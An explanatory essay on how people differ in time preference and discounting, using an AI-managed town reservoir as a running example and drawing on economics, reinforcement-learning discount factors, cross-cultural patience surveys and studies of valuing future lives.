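# Disagreement about time preference, and how an AI acting for many people should handle it

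## What time preference is and why an AI serving many people needs one

Time preference is the weight a person gives to an outcome according to when it happens. Most people would rather have a good thing sooner than later, but they vary greatly in how much they would give up to avoid the wait. Economists have long studied time preference in relation to saving, lending and public investment, and philosophers in relation to what the living owe to future generations. It becomes a practical problem in AI design when a system decides for several people who disagree about how long to wait.

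Suppose a town puts an AI system in charge of its reservoir, and a wet spring leaves more water than households need. Some residents want the surplus released now for farms and gardens, while others want it kept for next summer, which forecasters expect to be dry. They all accept that a litre next summer will do 10% more good than a litre today, but they give next year's benefits different weights. A resident who counts next year's benefits at 0.95 of this year's values a stored litre at 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 litres released today, and wants it kept. A neighbour who counts them at 0.85 values it at 1.1 × 0.85 = 0.935 litres, and wants it released.

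The break-even weight is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If the AI keeps the water, it acts as though next year counts for more than 0.91 of this year, and if it releases the water, it acts as though next year counts for less than that, even if no such number appears in its software. One choice only puts a bound on the weight, but a schedule of releases over many years either narrows it down or shows that the plan uses different weights at different dates. The AI cannot stay neutral by refusing to discount, because that gives every year equal weight, which the second resident rejects.

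### Discount factors and discount rates

The 0.95 in the example is a discount factor, the weight of an outcome one period later relative to the same outcome now. The discount rate is the percentage by which that weight falls with each year of delay, in this case 5%. A person with a low discount rate is called patient and one with a high rate impatient, without praise or blame. The philosopher Hilary Greaves's survey *Discounting for climate change*, which appeared in 2017 as *Discounting for Public Policy*, defines the weight as the most a society could give up today for one extra unit at some later date and still find the exchange worthwhile. If that amount is 0.22 units for a date a century away, then outcomes at that date have a weight of 0.22. A discount rate that a government uses in this way to make decisions for a whole society is called a social discount rate.

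The usual assumption, called exponential discounting, is that an outcome's weight shrinks by the same proportion in every period of delay. With a discount factor β, an outcome t periods away has the weight β<sup>t</sup>, so a yearly factor of 0.95 leaves a weight of 0.90 after two years and 0.60 after ten. The distinctive property of exponential discounting is that the trade-off between two dates depends only on the gap between them. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of artificial agents, illustrates this with a choice between $1 at one date and $1.10 one period later. An exponential discounter who would wait for the larger sum when the first date is today would also wait when it is ten years away, though many people are less consistent.

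Small differences in the discount rate compound into very large differences in weight over time. At a constant rate r, the weight after t years is e<sup>−rt</sup>, which gives the following figures.

| Yearly discount rate | Weight after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 1.5% | 86% | 47% | 22% |
| 3% | 74% | 22% | 5% |

If the town's dam will fail in a hundred years and do £100 million of damage unless somebody strengthens it now, the work is worth up to £90 million at a rate of 0.1% a year, £22 million at 1.5%, and only £5 million at 3%. The highest weight is 18 times the lowest over a century, whereas over ten years the two are close enough that a council might settle on the midpoint. Greaves traces the quarrel between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus over climate policy almost entirely to the difference between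 Stern's rate of 1.4% and Nordhaus's 5%.

### Why a person might discount without caring about time

Pure time preference means giving less weight to wellbeing only because it comes later. There are other reasons to discount the future. A pound next year may be worth less to someone because she will be richer by then and need it less. She may also never receive it, if she dies or the fund paying it collapses. And a pound today could earn interest in the meantime.

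The separation matters to the town because lost interest applies to money but not to water. Money in a common fund grows when people leave it alone, whereas some of the water in a reservoir evaporates. A resident could sensibly want to keep the fund and release the water without holding two different attitudes to time. Most people have in mind whether a project is better than consuming the money now, but interest bears on whether it is better than some other investment. Greaves points out that these are different questions. In a society that saves too little, a project can be better than consuming the money now but worse than another investment.

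The standard way to put these reasons together is the Ramsey rule. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, introduce it through two extreme characters. One is wholly indifferent to when he benefits, lives in a world where whatever he leaves unspent grows, and so invests everything and dies a rich man who lived in poverty. The other cares only for the present, borrows all she can and ends up just as poor. The best plan lies somewhere between them, and where it lies depends on how fast resources grow and how quickly extra spending stops adding to wellbeing. Economists trace the idea to a 1928 paper by the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, although the formula itself does not appear there:

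r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for consumption, meaning goods and money rather than wellbeing itself. The rate of pure time preference is δ, the yearly growth of consumption per person is g, and η measures how fast the value of extra income falls as people get richer. With η = 1, a 1% rise in consumption makes one more pound worth about 1% less to its owner, and with η = 2, about 2% less. The weight given to wellbeing falls at rate δ a year, and the wellbeing an extra pound buys falls at rate ηg because the person who gets it is richer. The value of a future pound is the product of that weight and that wellbeing, so it falls at the sum of the two rates, δ + ηg.

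Pure time preference can be a small part of a discount rate. It makes up a seventh of the rate the British government uses for short-term proposals, which HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, in force in early 2026, sets at 3.5%. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study that the Treasury commissioned, break the rate down into 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth (η = 1 and g = 2%) and 1% for the risk of catastrophe. For health the Treasury uses 1.5%, leaving out the growth term on the argument that it doesn't apply to health.

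Freeman and Groom recommend lowering the overall rate to 3% for the first thirty years. They would reduce the growth figure to 1.5%, raise η to 1.25 and change the allowances for risk, but they leave δ, the attitude to time, unchanged. So two residents who argue about whether 3.5% is too high may be disagreeing about economic forecasts, and evidence can help with that. Evidence helps much less with δ, and Freeman and Groom find few good estimates of what the public wants it to be. Some economists blur the distinction further by including the chance of human extinction in δ. Beard and Kaczmarek defend this practice, but it classes a judgement about risk as time preference.

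The usual derivation of the rule, as Greaves sets it out, assumes one benevolent planner with a single δ and treats everyone alive at a given date as equally well off. Someone has to supply δ before the calculation starts. If the town's residents hold different values of δ, the formula converts each value into a discount rate but gives no way to choose among them.

### The discount factor inside an artificial agent

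Engineers face the same choice when they build an agent by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more total reward. Engineers have to define that total, and the standard definition is a discounted sum, which is the reward now, plus γ times the next reward, plus γ<sup>2</sup> times the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ works just as β does for people. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, gives the example of a reward of 1 at the end of a task. With γ = 0.99, that reward is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

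Economists treat the discount factor, γ, as part of what a person wants, whereas in reinforcement learning it is often a tuning parameter that the user picks, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. The reasons for picking it are largely mathematical. In a task with no end, the sum of rewards can be infinite unless γ is below 1. A γ below 1 also guarantees that the standard calculation settles on a single answer. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the factor should ideally come from the task, but that in complicated tasks a lower one makes learning much more stable, even when the goal itself involves no discounting.

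*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025), for example, includes a simulated reservoir built from daily records of Lake Como in northern Italy between 1946 and 2010. Each day the agent decides how much water to release, and it loses points for failing to meet residents' demand, for letting the lake overflow and for letting it run too low. The stated objective is a plain sum over the year, with every day counting equally, but the training settings include a discount factor of 0.995 per day, listed alongside the batch size and the learning rate. Over 365 days that compounds to 0.16, so a shortage a year ahead has about a sixth of the weight of a shortage today.

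The agent still did well, beating simple rules of thumb across 13 test years, and the discounting may do little harm within a single year. A lake that has to carry water from a wet year to a drought two years later would be a harder test, because the weight given to the drought would be under 3%. The number is also hard to defend as an allowance for risk. The textbook overview does interpret γ as the chance that the interaction continues for another step, but 0.995 a day would then mean an implausible 84% chance that management of the lake stops within the year.

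The discount factor can change what an agent does. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, call discounting "a kind of mathematical hack" and give the example of a robot that starts at position 0 on a line and has to reach position 5. Each step costs 1 from position 0, 2 from position 1 and so on, so the trip costs 15 in all, after which the costs stop. If the robot stays at 0, it incurs a cost of 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying has a total discounted cost of only 10, while the trip comes to about 11.4, so the best policy by that measure is to stay. At 0.95, staying comes to 20 and the trip to about 13, so the robot goes. A town that pays for a leak every year because the repair looks expensive is in a similar position. If the town relied on an AI whose designer chose 0.9 to make training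 run smoothly, the designer would have made that decision for it.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training software for language models, the systems behind chatbots, sets the discount factor γ to 1, which means no discounting. A step in this setting is a fragment of text, not a day or a year. The model typically gets one reward when its answer is complete, so with γ = 1 a correct answer earns the same reward however long it is. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lowered γ to get shorter answers. This worked, though discounting too heavily could reduce accuracy in a small model. These discount factors don't show how a language model would weigh a drought ten years from now.

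Human feedback can also tilt a model towards the present. Training relies heavily on ratings that people give during or just after a conversation, and *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that this favours immediate satisfaction over longer-term consequences. If that is right, a model can have a discount factor of 1 and still lean towards the short term, even if nobody chose this. Pitis (2019) had already observed in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that nobody had shown a fixed discount factor to be a suitable model of human preferences in general.

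### Whose outcomes the AI controls

How much trouble differing time preferences cause depends on what the AI is deciding, and for whom.

The easiest case is an AI that serves one person. *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts treatment for a patient with type 2 diabetes. The patient might want aggressive short-term control of blood sugar before an important event and a more conservative approach at quieter times. The patient could change the discount factor, and the system would adjust the treatment to match without retraining. What the patient wants today can still conflict with what the same patient will want in ten years, but resolving that conflict doesn't require one person to give something up for another.

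An AI may also serve many people whose outcomes it can separate. If the town's common fund consists of individual accounts, the AI can pay an impatient resident this year and leave a patient neighbour's money invested, so neither has to adopt the other's rate. Real funds are often only partly separable. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), researchers trained an AI "social planner" to distribute resources from a common pool to human players, who could return them with interest or keep them. The planner could treat players individually, and it temporarily gave less to those who failed to return resources. But its generosity also depended on how much was in the pool, which all the players shared.

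The remaining case is an AI that must choose one outcome for everyone to share. The reservoir can have only one water level on the first of September, so the AI cannot keep it high for patient households and low for impatient ones. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of a household robot that serves Alice and her husband Bob, and sees no reason to assume that the couple share a time preference. He notes that earlier work on combining several objectives in one agent made that assumption without justifying it. The assumption is convenient because it removes the problem. Without it, unless one plan happens to be best at every resident's discount rate, whatever the AI does with the water will favor some people's time preferences over others'.

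## How much individuals and cultures differ, and how much of the difference is preference

The two residents in the reservoir example had discount factors of 0.95 and 0.85. When researchers ask real people to choose between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later, they find much wider differences, mostly between people in the same country. It is less clear how much of this variation is time preference. A patient person who is short of cash, or who doubts that the later payment will arrive, can give the same answers as an impatient one.

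### How researchers measure patience

Researchers usually measure time preference by offering people a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. In one widely used version, an interviewer asks whether the respondent would rather have 100 euros today or 154 euros in 12 months, assuming that prices stay the same. If the respondent takes the 100 euros, the interviewer next raises the later sum to 185, and otherwise lowers it to 125. Five such questions, known as a staircase, narrow the answer to within a few euros. Someone who refuses 154, accepts 185, refuses 169, accepts 177 and accepts 173 needs between 169 and 173 euros to wait a year. That gives a yearly discount factor for money of about 0.58.

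This staircase is part of the Global Preference Survey. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) combines it with people's own ratings, from 0 to 10, of how willing they are to give up something good today for a larger benefit later. The staircase counts for 71% of the final score and the self-rating for 29%. Staircase scores run from 1 to 32. If the town's two residents treated money as they treat water, the patient one would score 31 and the impatient one 27, both near the top of the scale.

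The money in these questions is imaginary, so people might choose differently if it were real. Falk and colleagues chose their questions by having 409 German students answer a long list of candidates and also make choices with real money, then keeping the questions that best predicted the real choices. Other researchers use real payments. *Grit, discounting, & time inconsistency*, for example, measures impatience this way in more than 3,000 members of a representative Dutch panel. *Universal time preference* (Rieger, Wang and Hens, 2021) cites several studies in which real payment did not significantly change the answers.

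A more serious problem is that different measures can give conflicting results for the same person. George, Moll and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification*, gave 226 people both hypothetical questions about delayed rewards and tasks in which they experienced the delays. The two measures were unrelated, and neither predicted how people handled time in their daily lives. Waiting through a delay may be different from planning for next year's money. Still, the result is a reason not to treat one short test as a measure of someone's general attitude to the future.

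### Differences between countries and between neighbours

The Global Preference Survey covers 80,000 people in 76 countries, which hold about 90% of the world's population. The polling company Gallup interviewed a representative sample of around 1,000 people in most of these countries in 2012. The researchers scaled the sums of money offered to each country's median household income, so that they meant roughly as much in Malawi as in Sweden. The table gives regional averages, in standard deviations above or below the average person in the world.

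| Region | Average patience |
|---|---|
| United States, Canada and Australia | 0.73 |
| Western Europe | 0.49 |
| South and East Asia | 0.00 |
| Eastern Europe | −0.12 |
| North Africa and the Middle East | −0.14 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −0.16 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | −0.21 |

The ten most patient countries in the survey are all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world. China, Japan and South Korea are more patient than the rest of Asia. In 83% of country pairs, average patience differs by more than sampling error would explain.

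Differences between countries make up only 13.5% of the variation in patience, and the rest is between people in the same country. By a rough calculation that assumes the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Latin American would be more patient than a randomly chosen person from the United States, Canada or Australia about one time in four.

The 13.5% estimate for the share of variation between countries is probably too low, because random error in people's answers adds to the variation within countries but mostly cancels out in national averages. When people answer questions like these twice, the two sets of answers typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.6. Correcting for this error would raise the share between countries to about a quarter. With a correlation as low as 0.33, the share would be about 40%, and Falk and colleagues are confident that the true figure is below half. If close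 to half of the measured variation is noise, one staircase also provides fairly little information about the person who answered it.

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, found a similar split with different questions. They asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between about a tenth of the average monthly household income now and 10% more in a year. In the United States this meant $500 or $550. They then varied the amounts, repeated the choices with a larger sum, and asked about paying money as well as receiving it. Differences between countries explained at most 20% of the variation in how strongly people discounted.

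The two studies disagree about which countries are patient. Ruggeri and colleagues found Japan the most patient of 61 countries and Argentina the least, but no Asian country is among the ten most patient in the Global Preference Survey. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) also finds the Japanese more patient than Americans, with 68.6% of its Japanese participants choosing later over earlier income, compared with 41.8% of its American participants. Some of the disagreement may come from sampling, since Ruggeri and colleagues had a median of 209 people per country and their samples were not always representative.

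Rieger and colleagues looked for what such studies have in common by pooling ten measures from six projects, covering 117 countries and regions. One project was Wang and co-authors' survey of 53 countries, and another recorded how fast people walk, how accurate the clocks are and how quickly post offices serve customers. A single factor accounts for about a third of the variation between countries in the ten measures, so the measures overlap, but most of the variation isn't shared. Rieger and colleagues advise against using their data to rank countries.

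In almost every country, people who rate themselves as good at maths are more patient, but those at the top of the maths scale are only about 0.28 standard deviations more patient than those at the bottom. Women are slightly less patient than men on average, but the difference is statistically significant in only about a third of countries. In rich countries, middle-aged people are the most patient, while elsewhere patience declines steadily with age. In the data from *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards*, older people discounted delayed rewards less than younger people at low and middle incomes, but not at the highest. *Patience and Comparative Development* (Sunde, Dohmen and colleagues, 2021) calculates that age, gender and maths skills together explain about 2% of the variation between individuals in the Global Preference Survey. So an AI that guessed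 a resident's patience from her demographic profile would do little better than chance.

Patience is correlated with saving, schooling and income. A person one standard deviation more patient than average is about 15% more likely to have saved money in the past year, and tends to have more schooling. The correlations are much stronger between countries. A country's average patience correlates at 0.65 with its average years of schooling, and statistically accounts for about 40% of the differences in income per person.

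Patience is much more weakly linked to income among individuals than among countries. Sunde and colleagues find that, across countries, one standard deviation more patience goes with an income more than five times as high. Across regions of the same country, income is about 19% higher, and across individuals in the same country, about 5% higher. Measurement error explains some of this, since an individual's score is noisier than a country's average. They also propose an economic explanation, in which a patient population builds up capital and education that make everybody there more productive, including the impatient. Their model can roughly reproduce the pattern if they assume that one person's education benefits others enough. But the pattern would also appear if something about rich countries, such as stable prices and reliable banks, led everyone in them to answer more patiently.

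### Language, farming and religion

If whole populations differ in patience, their cultures might be the reason. The most tested cultural explanation is grammatical. English speakers predicting the weather have to say that it *will* rain tomorrow, while Dutch speakers can say the equivalent of "it rains tomorrow". The economist Keith Chen proposed in 2013 that a compulsory future tense makes the future feel more distant, or more distinct from the present, so people discount it more.

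A fair amount of evidence supports this hypothesis. Chen found that speakers of languages without a compulsory future tense, such as Dutch, were more likely to save, retired with more assets and smoked less. *Language and economic behaviour* (Robertson, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work with similar results, including a finding that German-speaking households in Switzerland save more than French-speaking ones. In the strongest study it cites, bilingual people discounted the future less when researchers addressed them in the language without a compulsory future tense. The Global Preference Survey found the same pattern between countries (a correlation of 0.32) and between people in the same country who answered in different languages.

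But the mechanism has done badly in tests. In at least eight experiments, wording the choice in the future tense rather than the present made no difference. Dutch speakers also rate future events as further away than English speakers do, the reverse of what Chen's idea predicts. Robertson and colleagues then tested the missing step directly by asking English and Dutch speakers to complete sentences about the future, counting how often each person used a future tense, and giving the same people choices between sums of money. The more English speakers used the future tense, the less they discounted. The researchers suggest that *will* mainly expresses certainty, and that words such as *may* and *might* could explain the national differences. That is still a guess, but their results make the original explanation hard to keep.

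There is another reason to be careful with correlations of this kind. Some languages, such as English, do not let speakers drop pronouns, and researchers originally thought this feature might be associated with individualism and weaker concern for others. Across countries, it is unrelated to altruism or trust, but it correlates with patience at 0.57, much more strongly than the future tense does. No theory had predicted this. It is most likely because the countries with this kind of grammar are disproportionately rich and northern European in origin, and so have many other things in common.

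The farming explanation comes from the economists Oded Galor and Ömer Özak, who argue that patience spread where crops rewarded people for waiting. They found that populations whose ancestors had land well suited to crops score higher on long-term orientation, a measure from an older survey of IBM employees. Using their own measure of patience, Falk and colleagues found a correlation with crop suitability of only 0.11, which was not significant, and a correlation with general agricultural suitability of about zero. The effect either depends on how patience is defined or does not exist.

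Religion has held up better as an explanation. The sociologist Max Weber argued that Protestantism encouraged people to work and save for the future, and countries with more Protestants do tend to be more patient (a correlation of 0.45). The correlation survives when Falk and colleagues look only at Europe or only at mainly Christian countries. Individualistic countries also tend to be more patient (0.65), and countries where family ties matter most tend to be less so (−0.57). These correlations cover at most 76 countries and don't control for wealth, and Protestantism could be a proxy for other differences between countries such as Sweden and Bolivia.

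Wang and co-authors' survey is the best evidence that culture affects discounting beyond the effect of wealth. *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* (Boyer, Lienard and Xu, 2012) summarises an early version covering 45 countries, in which discounting had little or no correlation with income, inflation or interest rates but varied with cultural attitudes to time. Outside the West, however, the participants were economics and business students, who may be well protected from the hardships that affect other people's answers. The survey could therefore easily understate the role of circumstances.

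### Why a patient person might take the money now

A man with no pure time preference, who cares about next year exactly as much as this one, can still get the lowest possible score for patience. This could happen if he has lost his job and has 200 euros to live on this month, but expects to have 1,000 euros a month by this time next year. If a given percentage rise in spending does him equal good whatever his income, as in the Ramsey rule with η = 1, he will take the money today every time. A hundred euros today would raise his spending by 50%, while the 154 euros in a year would raise it by 15%, and even the 215 euros at the top of the staircase would raise it by only 22%. He would do better to wait if he could borrow cheaply against his future wages, but people in his position often can't.

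Rising prices have the same effect. If prices go up by 60% in a year, 154 euros next year will buy what 96 euros buys today, so it is sensible to refuse it. In pilot tests of the Global Preference Survey in 22 countries, some respondents who had lived through high inflation said they would always take the immediate payment for this reason. The researchers added an instruction to assume that prices stay the same, but people may not be able to set aside years of experience during an interview. Ruggeri and colleagues found an extreme preference for money now in countries with hyperinflation. Oddly, people there did not discount payments they would have to make as extremely, although impatience and inflation are both reasons to put off a fixed bill.

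Respondents may also doubt that the later payment will come. Someone with a discount factor of 0.95 who sees only a 60% chance of receiving the 154 euros values it at 0.95 × 0.6 × 154, or about 88 euros, so she takes the 100. Boyer and colleagues compared about a hundred people in three places and found the steepest discounting among Turkana herders in Kenya, who live with drought, theft and armed raids. The herders expected as much help from neighbours and relatives as city dwellers in China and students in the United States did, but they had much less confidence in local officials than the Americans. The groups were too small and too different for the comparison to isolate the cause, but a herder who might lose his animals next month has good reason to want the money now.

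A short life expectancy is a weaker explanation for most adults. A person who turned down 154 euros only because she might not live to collect it would have to think she had about a one in three chance of dying within the year.

Present bias, by contrast, is a feature of the person rather than the surroundings. It is impatience about the immediate present beyond any steady discounting. Ruggeri and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $500 now to $550 in a year, but also prefers $550 in two years to $500 in one year. Both choices involve waiting a year for an extra $50, but she prefers the smaller sum only when it is immediate. A year later, when the $500 in the second choice is available immediately, she will want to switch to it.

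It was one of five inconsistent patterns the researchers looked for. Just over half of participants (54%) showed at least one, and all five appeared in every country. The most common, at 40%, was discounting gains more than losses, for example by choosing to receive $500 now over $550 in a year, but also choosing to pay $500 now over $550 in a year. Richer and poorer people were about equally prone to most of these patterns, which counts against the idea that poor people are worse at making decisions.

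The Global Preference Survey only has people compare today with a year from now, so it can't distinguish present bias from steady impatience. Wang and co-authors separated the two by asking about delays of one year and ten years. Across the 40 countries that both surveys cover, the Global Preference Survey's patience scores correlate at 0.54 with the measure of present bias (patient countries show less of it) and at 0.38 with the measure of long-run discounting. With only 40 countries, the difference between these correlations could be due to chance. Still, some of the patience that the Global Preference Survey measures seems to be the absence of present bias.

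### Separating hardship from preference

Researchers can try to separate time preference from a shortage of cash by asking people about work as well as money. People who care less about the future should put off unpleasant work as readily as they take early payments, while people who are only short of cash should be impatient only about money. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (Molnar, Rondinelli and Wong, 2026) cites two studies that tried this, Carvalho et al. (2016) and Dean and Sautmann (2021). In both, people with fewer financial resources looked more impatient when they chose between sums of money at different dates, but not when they chose when to do tasks that required real effort.

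Another way is to follow the same households over time. The Bank of Italy's regular survey of household finances has in some years included a question about taking money now or later. Using data from before 2009, Molnar and colleagues found that impatient answers tended to precede a rise in income. This makes sense if a temporary shortage had caused the impatience, since income usually recovers after such a shortage, whereas a fixed trait would not come and go with a household's income.

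Ruggeri and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relation between a person's discounting and how their income compared with the national median. In their data, discounting was related to savings and other assets, and to national conditions such as inequality and inflation. The two findings can be reconciled, because someone with a low but steady income may not be short of cash this month, and a good income may not help much without savings. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that anyone in a harsh financial environment is likely to favour the present, even if they have a higher income than their neighbours.

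Molnar and colleagues tried to tell hardship from preference by looking at people's spending as well as their answers. Both a loss of money and a real increase in impatience make people say they would rather have money now. But people who have lost money usually spend less, while people who have become more impatient spend more if they have savings to draw on. The study used the earthquake that struck the Italian city of L'Aquila in April 2009 and killed 309 people. It compared households in places where the ground shook but no buildings were damaged with households equally far from the epicentre that felt no shaking because of the local geology. The shaken households received no reconstruction money, and their incomes moved in parallel with those of the other group.

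After the earthquake, the shaken households gave more impatient answers, and those with savings also spent about 11% (€175) more a month. They drew this from their savings, which were noticeably lower seven years later. By the logic of the test, this was a real change in time preference. The researchers considered whether people had come to expect shorter lives, but calculated that this would explain the change only if 40-year-olds expected to live half as many more years as before. They think the cause was stress, since the effect was strongest among the elderly and people in poor health.

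People gave much more impatient answers in areas where the earthquake destroyed homes. Discount factors within 40 kilometres of the epicentre were 3.9 percentage points lower than those of households further away, while the drop was about 1.7 points in places that shook without damage. Molnar and colleagues attribute most of the gap to financial hardship. If they are right, more than half of the worst-hit people's apparent impatience came from hardship rather than preference.

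The study shows the direction of a change in preference but not its size. It also has to leave out households that live from one payday to the next, because they cannot spend more however impatient they become. The impatient answers of these households are the hardest to interpret. Even where the test finds a change in preference, it is not obvious that a person would want others to act on a change caused by the shock of an earthquake.

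Sunde and colleagues tested whether something else explains the link between patience and national income by adding other explanations one at a time. Among countries on the same continent, one standard deviation of patience goes with an income about six times as high. Allowing for inflation and interest rates does not weaken this link. Allowing for life expectancy reduces the figure to about three times, and allowing for property rights and democracy reduces it to about twice. Patience therefore overlaps heavily with long lives and secure property. Good institutions may make it safer to wait, or patient people may build better institutions, and controls of this kind can't distinguish between these explanations.

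The same paper tests whether wealth makes people patient. If it did, countries that are rich because they happen to have oil should score higher on patience, but they don't. However, oil money often goes to governments rather than households, which weakens this evidence. Rieger and colleagues think the influence runs both ways, because patient countries may grow richer and richer countries are stable enough for people to plan ahead.

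This matters for an AI that learns what people want from their choices. Suppose the town's AI sees in residents' bank records that poorer households spend extra money almost at once. Ruggeri and colleagues show how this can mislead. When the American government sent out payments during the pandemic in 2020, people on low incomes immediately spent 23 times more than usual, compared with about 10 times more for everyone else. But people on low incomes usually spent little. After the first few days the patterns were almost identical, and the richest group spent the most in dollars.

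If the AI took the burst of spending as a sign of a high discount rate, it might release the reservoir early on behalf of the town's poorest residents and leave them with the least protection in a dry summer. Hardship and preference also call for different responses. Molnar and colleagues point out that giving people money can reverse impatience caused by a lack of it, but not a real change in preference. An AI that can't tell hardship from preference could at least ask again after payday, ask about things other than money, and check whether the answers change when a household's finances improve.

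### What choices about money leave out

Choices between sums of money may not reveal a person's time preference, even if she is comfortable, trusts the payer and has no present bias. Suppose she owes money on a credit card at 20% interest. She should take 100 euros today over 115 in a year, because using the 100 to pay down the card will leave her owing 120 less by then. If the later sum were 125, she should wait. Both answers follow from the card's interest rate, whatever her attitude to the future. Choices about something she could not borrow or invest, such as pain or effort, would reveal more about how she weighs her own wellbeing over time.

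People's private choices are also weak evidence of what they want for others. Someone who spends her wages on payday may still want her town to maintain its dam. *Time Preference and Tax Burden Acceptance* (2026) reviews experiments on time preference and generosity, and argues that people do not simply discount benefits to society at the rate they apply to their own.

The dam example also shows how badly private discount rates work over long periods. With the impatient resident's discount factor of 0.85, preventing £100 million of damage in a hundred years would be worth about £9 today. At 0.65, the factor at which people are indifferent in the first staircase question, it would be worth far less than a penny. Very few people who choose 100 euros now over 154 in 12 months can have meant this. They were deciding when to receive their own money within a year, not how to value damage to other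 people a century from now. The staircase questions don't address the moral question of whether one may care less about those people.

People's choices can even be the opposite of their stated ideals. One of the ten measures that Rieger and colleagues pooled comes from questions about how much people value looking ahead. Across 43 countries, it correlates at −0.54 with patience in the Global Preference Survey, so populations that value looking ahead more tend to take the money now more often. Perhaps people with unstable incomes and prices want to plan more than they can. If so, an AI that inferred their values only from their financial choices would conclude that they care little about the future, when many of them want more security in it.

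## Whether caring less about the future is a mistake or a value

Hardship, inflation and distrust explain much of people's apparent impatience, but probably not all of it. A town, or an AI acting for one, has to decide whether to respect the rest as a preference or correct it as a mistake. The answer depends partly on whose wellbeing the impatient person is discounting.

### Three attitudes with one name

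A person can discount her own later wellbeing, as a 30-year-old does when she saves nothing because old age seems far off. She can discount other people's later wellbeing, including that of people not yet born. She can also have a view on how much weight a society should give to later wellbeing when it decides for everyone. Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, separates the first two because discussions often treat them as the same thing.

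One person can use different discount rates for her own wellbeing, for other people's, and for her government's decisions without contradicting herself. Suppose a resident discounts her own wellbeing at 5% a year, so a pleasant year four decades from now has 14% of the weight of a pleasant year today. Her rate for other people is zero, because she sees no reason why a stranger's illness should matter less for happening in forty years. But she thinks an elected council owes something extra to the people who elected it, so she would like the town to use a rate of 1%, which gives wellbeing in forty years 67% of the weight of wellbeing today.

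Some evidence suggests that people can be impatient for themselves without being impatient about public policy. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, cites two surveys that measured both private impatience and attitudes to public policy. In one, people who were more impatient for themselves were less impatient about policy. In the other, private impatience had no relation to support for four policies with long-term benefits.

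### What people say about saving lives

In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) asked roughly 3,000 American households to choose between ways of saving lives. In a typical question, pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people in 25 years, and the government could afford only one of two equally expensive programmes, one that would save the 100 now or one that would save the 200 later. A follow-up question changed the later number or the delay. The researchers used the answers to estimate how many later lives the median respondent treated as equal to one life today.

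| Delay | Later lives equal to one life today | Yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8% |

The yearly rate at which people discounted lives fell as the delay grew. They also disagreed widely. With a delay of a century, 47% would rather save 100 people today than 7,000 later, while about 10% preferred to save lives in the future even when that meant saving fewer.

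Many of these answers probably don't reflect pure time preference. In one of the surveys, Cropper and colleagues asked the people who always chose to save lives now why they did so. About 31% said technological progress would provide other ways to save people in the future, and 15% said the future is uncertain. Someone who expects a cure for cancer within a century can still think a cancer death in a hundred years would be just as bad as one today. Another 32% said one should live day by day, which is closer to pure time preference. Respondents who always took $10,000 now over a larger sum later also discounted lives more heavily, which doesn't fit well with the surveys Lloyd cites.

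The psychologist Shane Frederick showed in 2003 that the answers depend heavily on the question. He asked people how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to be as good as saving 100 lives this year. The median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year, whereas the estimate in the table implies 4,400 lives. When he asked people to compare a death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, 64% called them equally bad. When he asked about generations, 80% preferred saving 100 people in each of three generations to saving 300 in their own and nobody later. Anyone who discounted later lives at all, and cared only about the discounted total, would have chosen to save the 300.

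Each wording raises different considerations. Frederick suggested that asking people to choose between saving fewer lives now and more lives later may imply that later lives should count for less, and people may also doubt that the later programme will work. The question about three generations raises fairness, so the 80% may have cared more about equality than about time. Lloyd adds that someone can think two deaths equally bad and still believe she has a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one. He points to another of Frederick's questions, in which 54% chose a programme that saved 45 more people now and 55 fewer in 25 years.

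The largest of these surveys found little favouritism towards the present. In *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?*, Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017) asked a representative sample of British adults to choose between three health policies, each of which would save six million lives. The first would save 3 million in the respondent's own generation, 2 million in their children's and 1 million in their grandchildren's. The second would save 2 million in each generation, and the third would save nobody in the respondent's own generation and 3 million in each of the next two. Only 13% chose the policy that favoured their own generation, while 54% chose the equal split and 26% chose the policy that saved nobody in their own generation.

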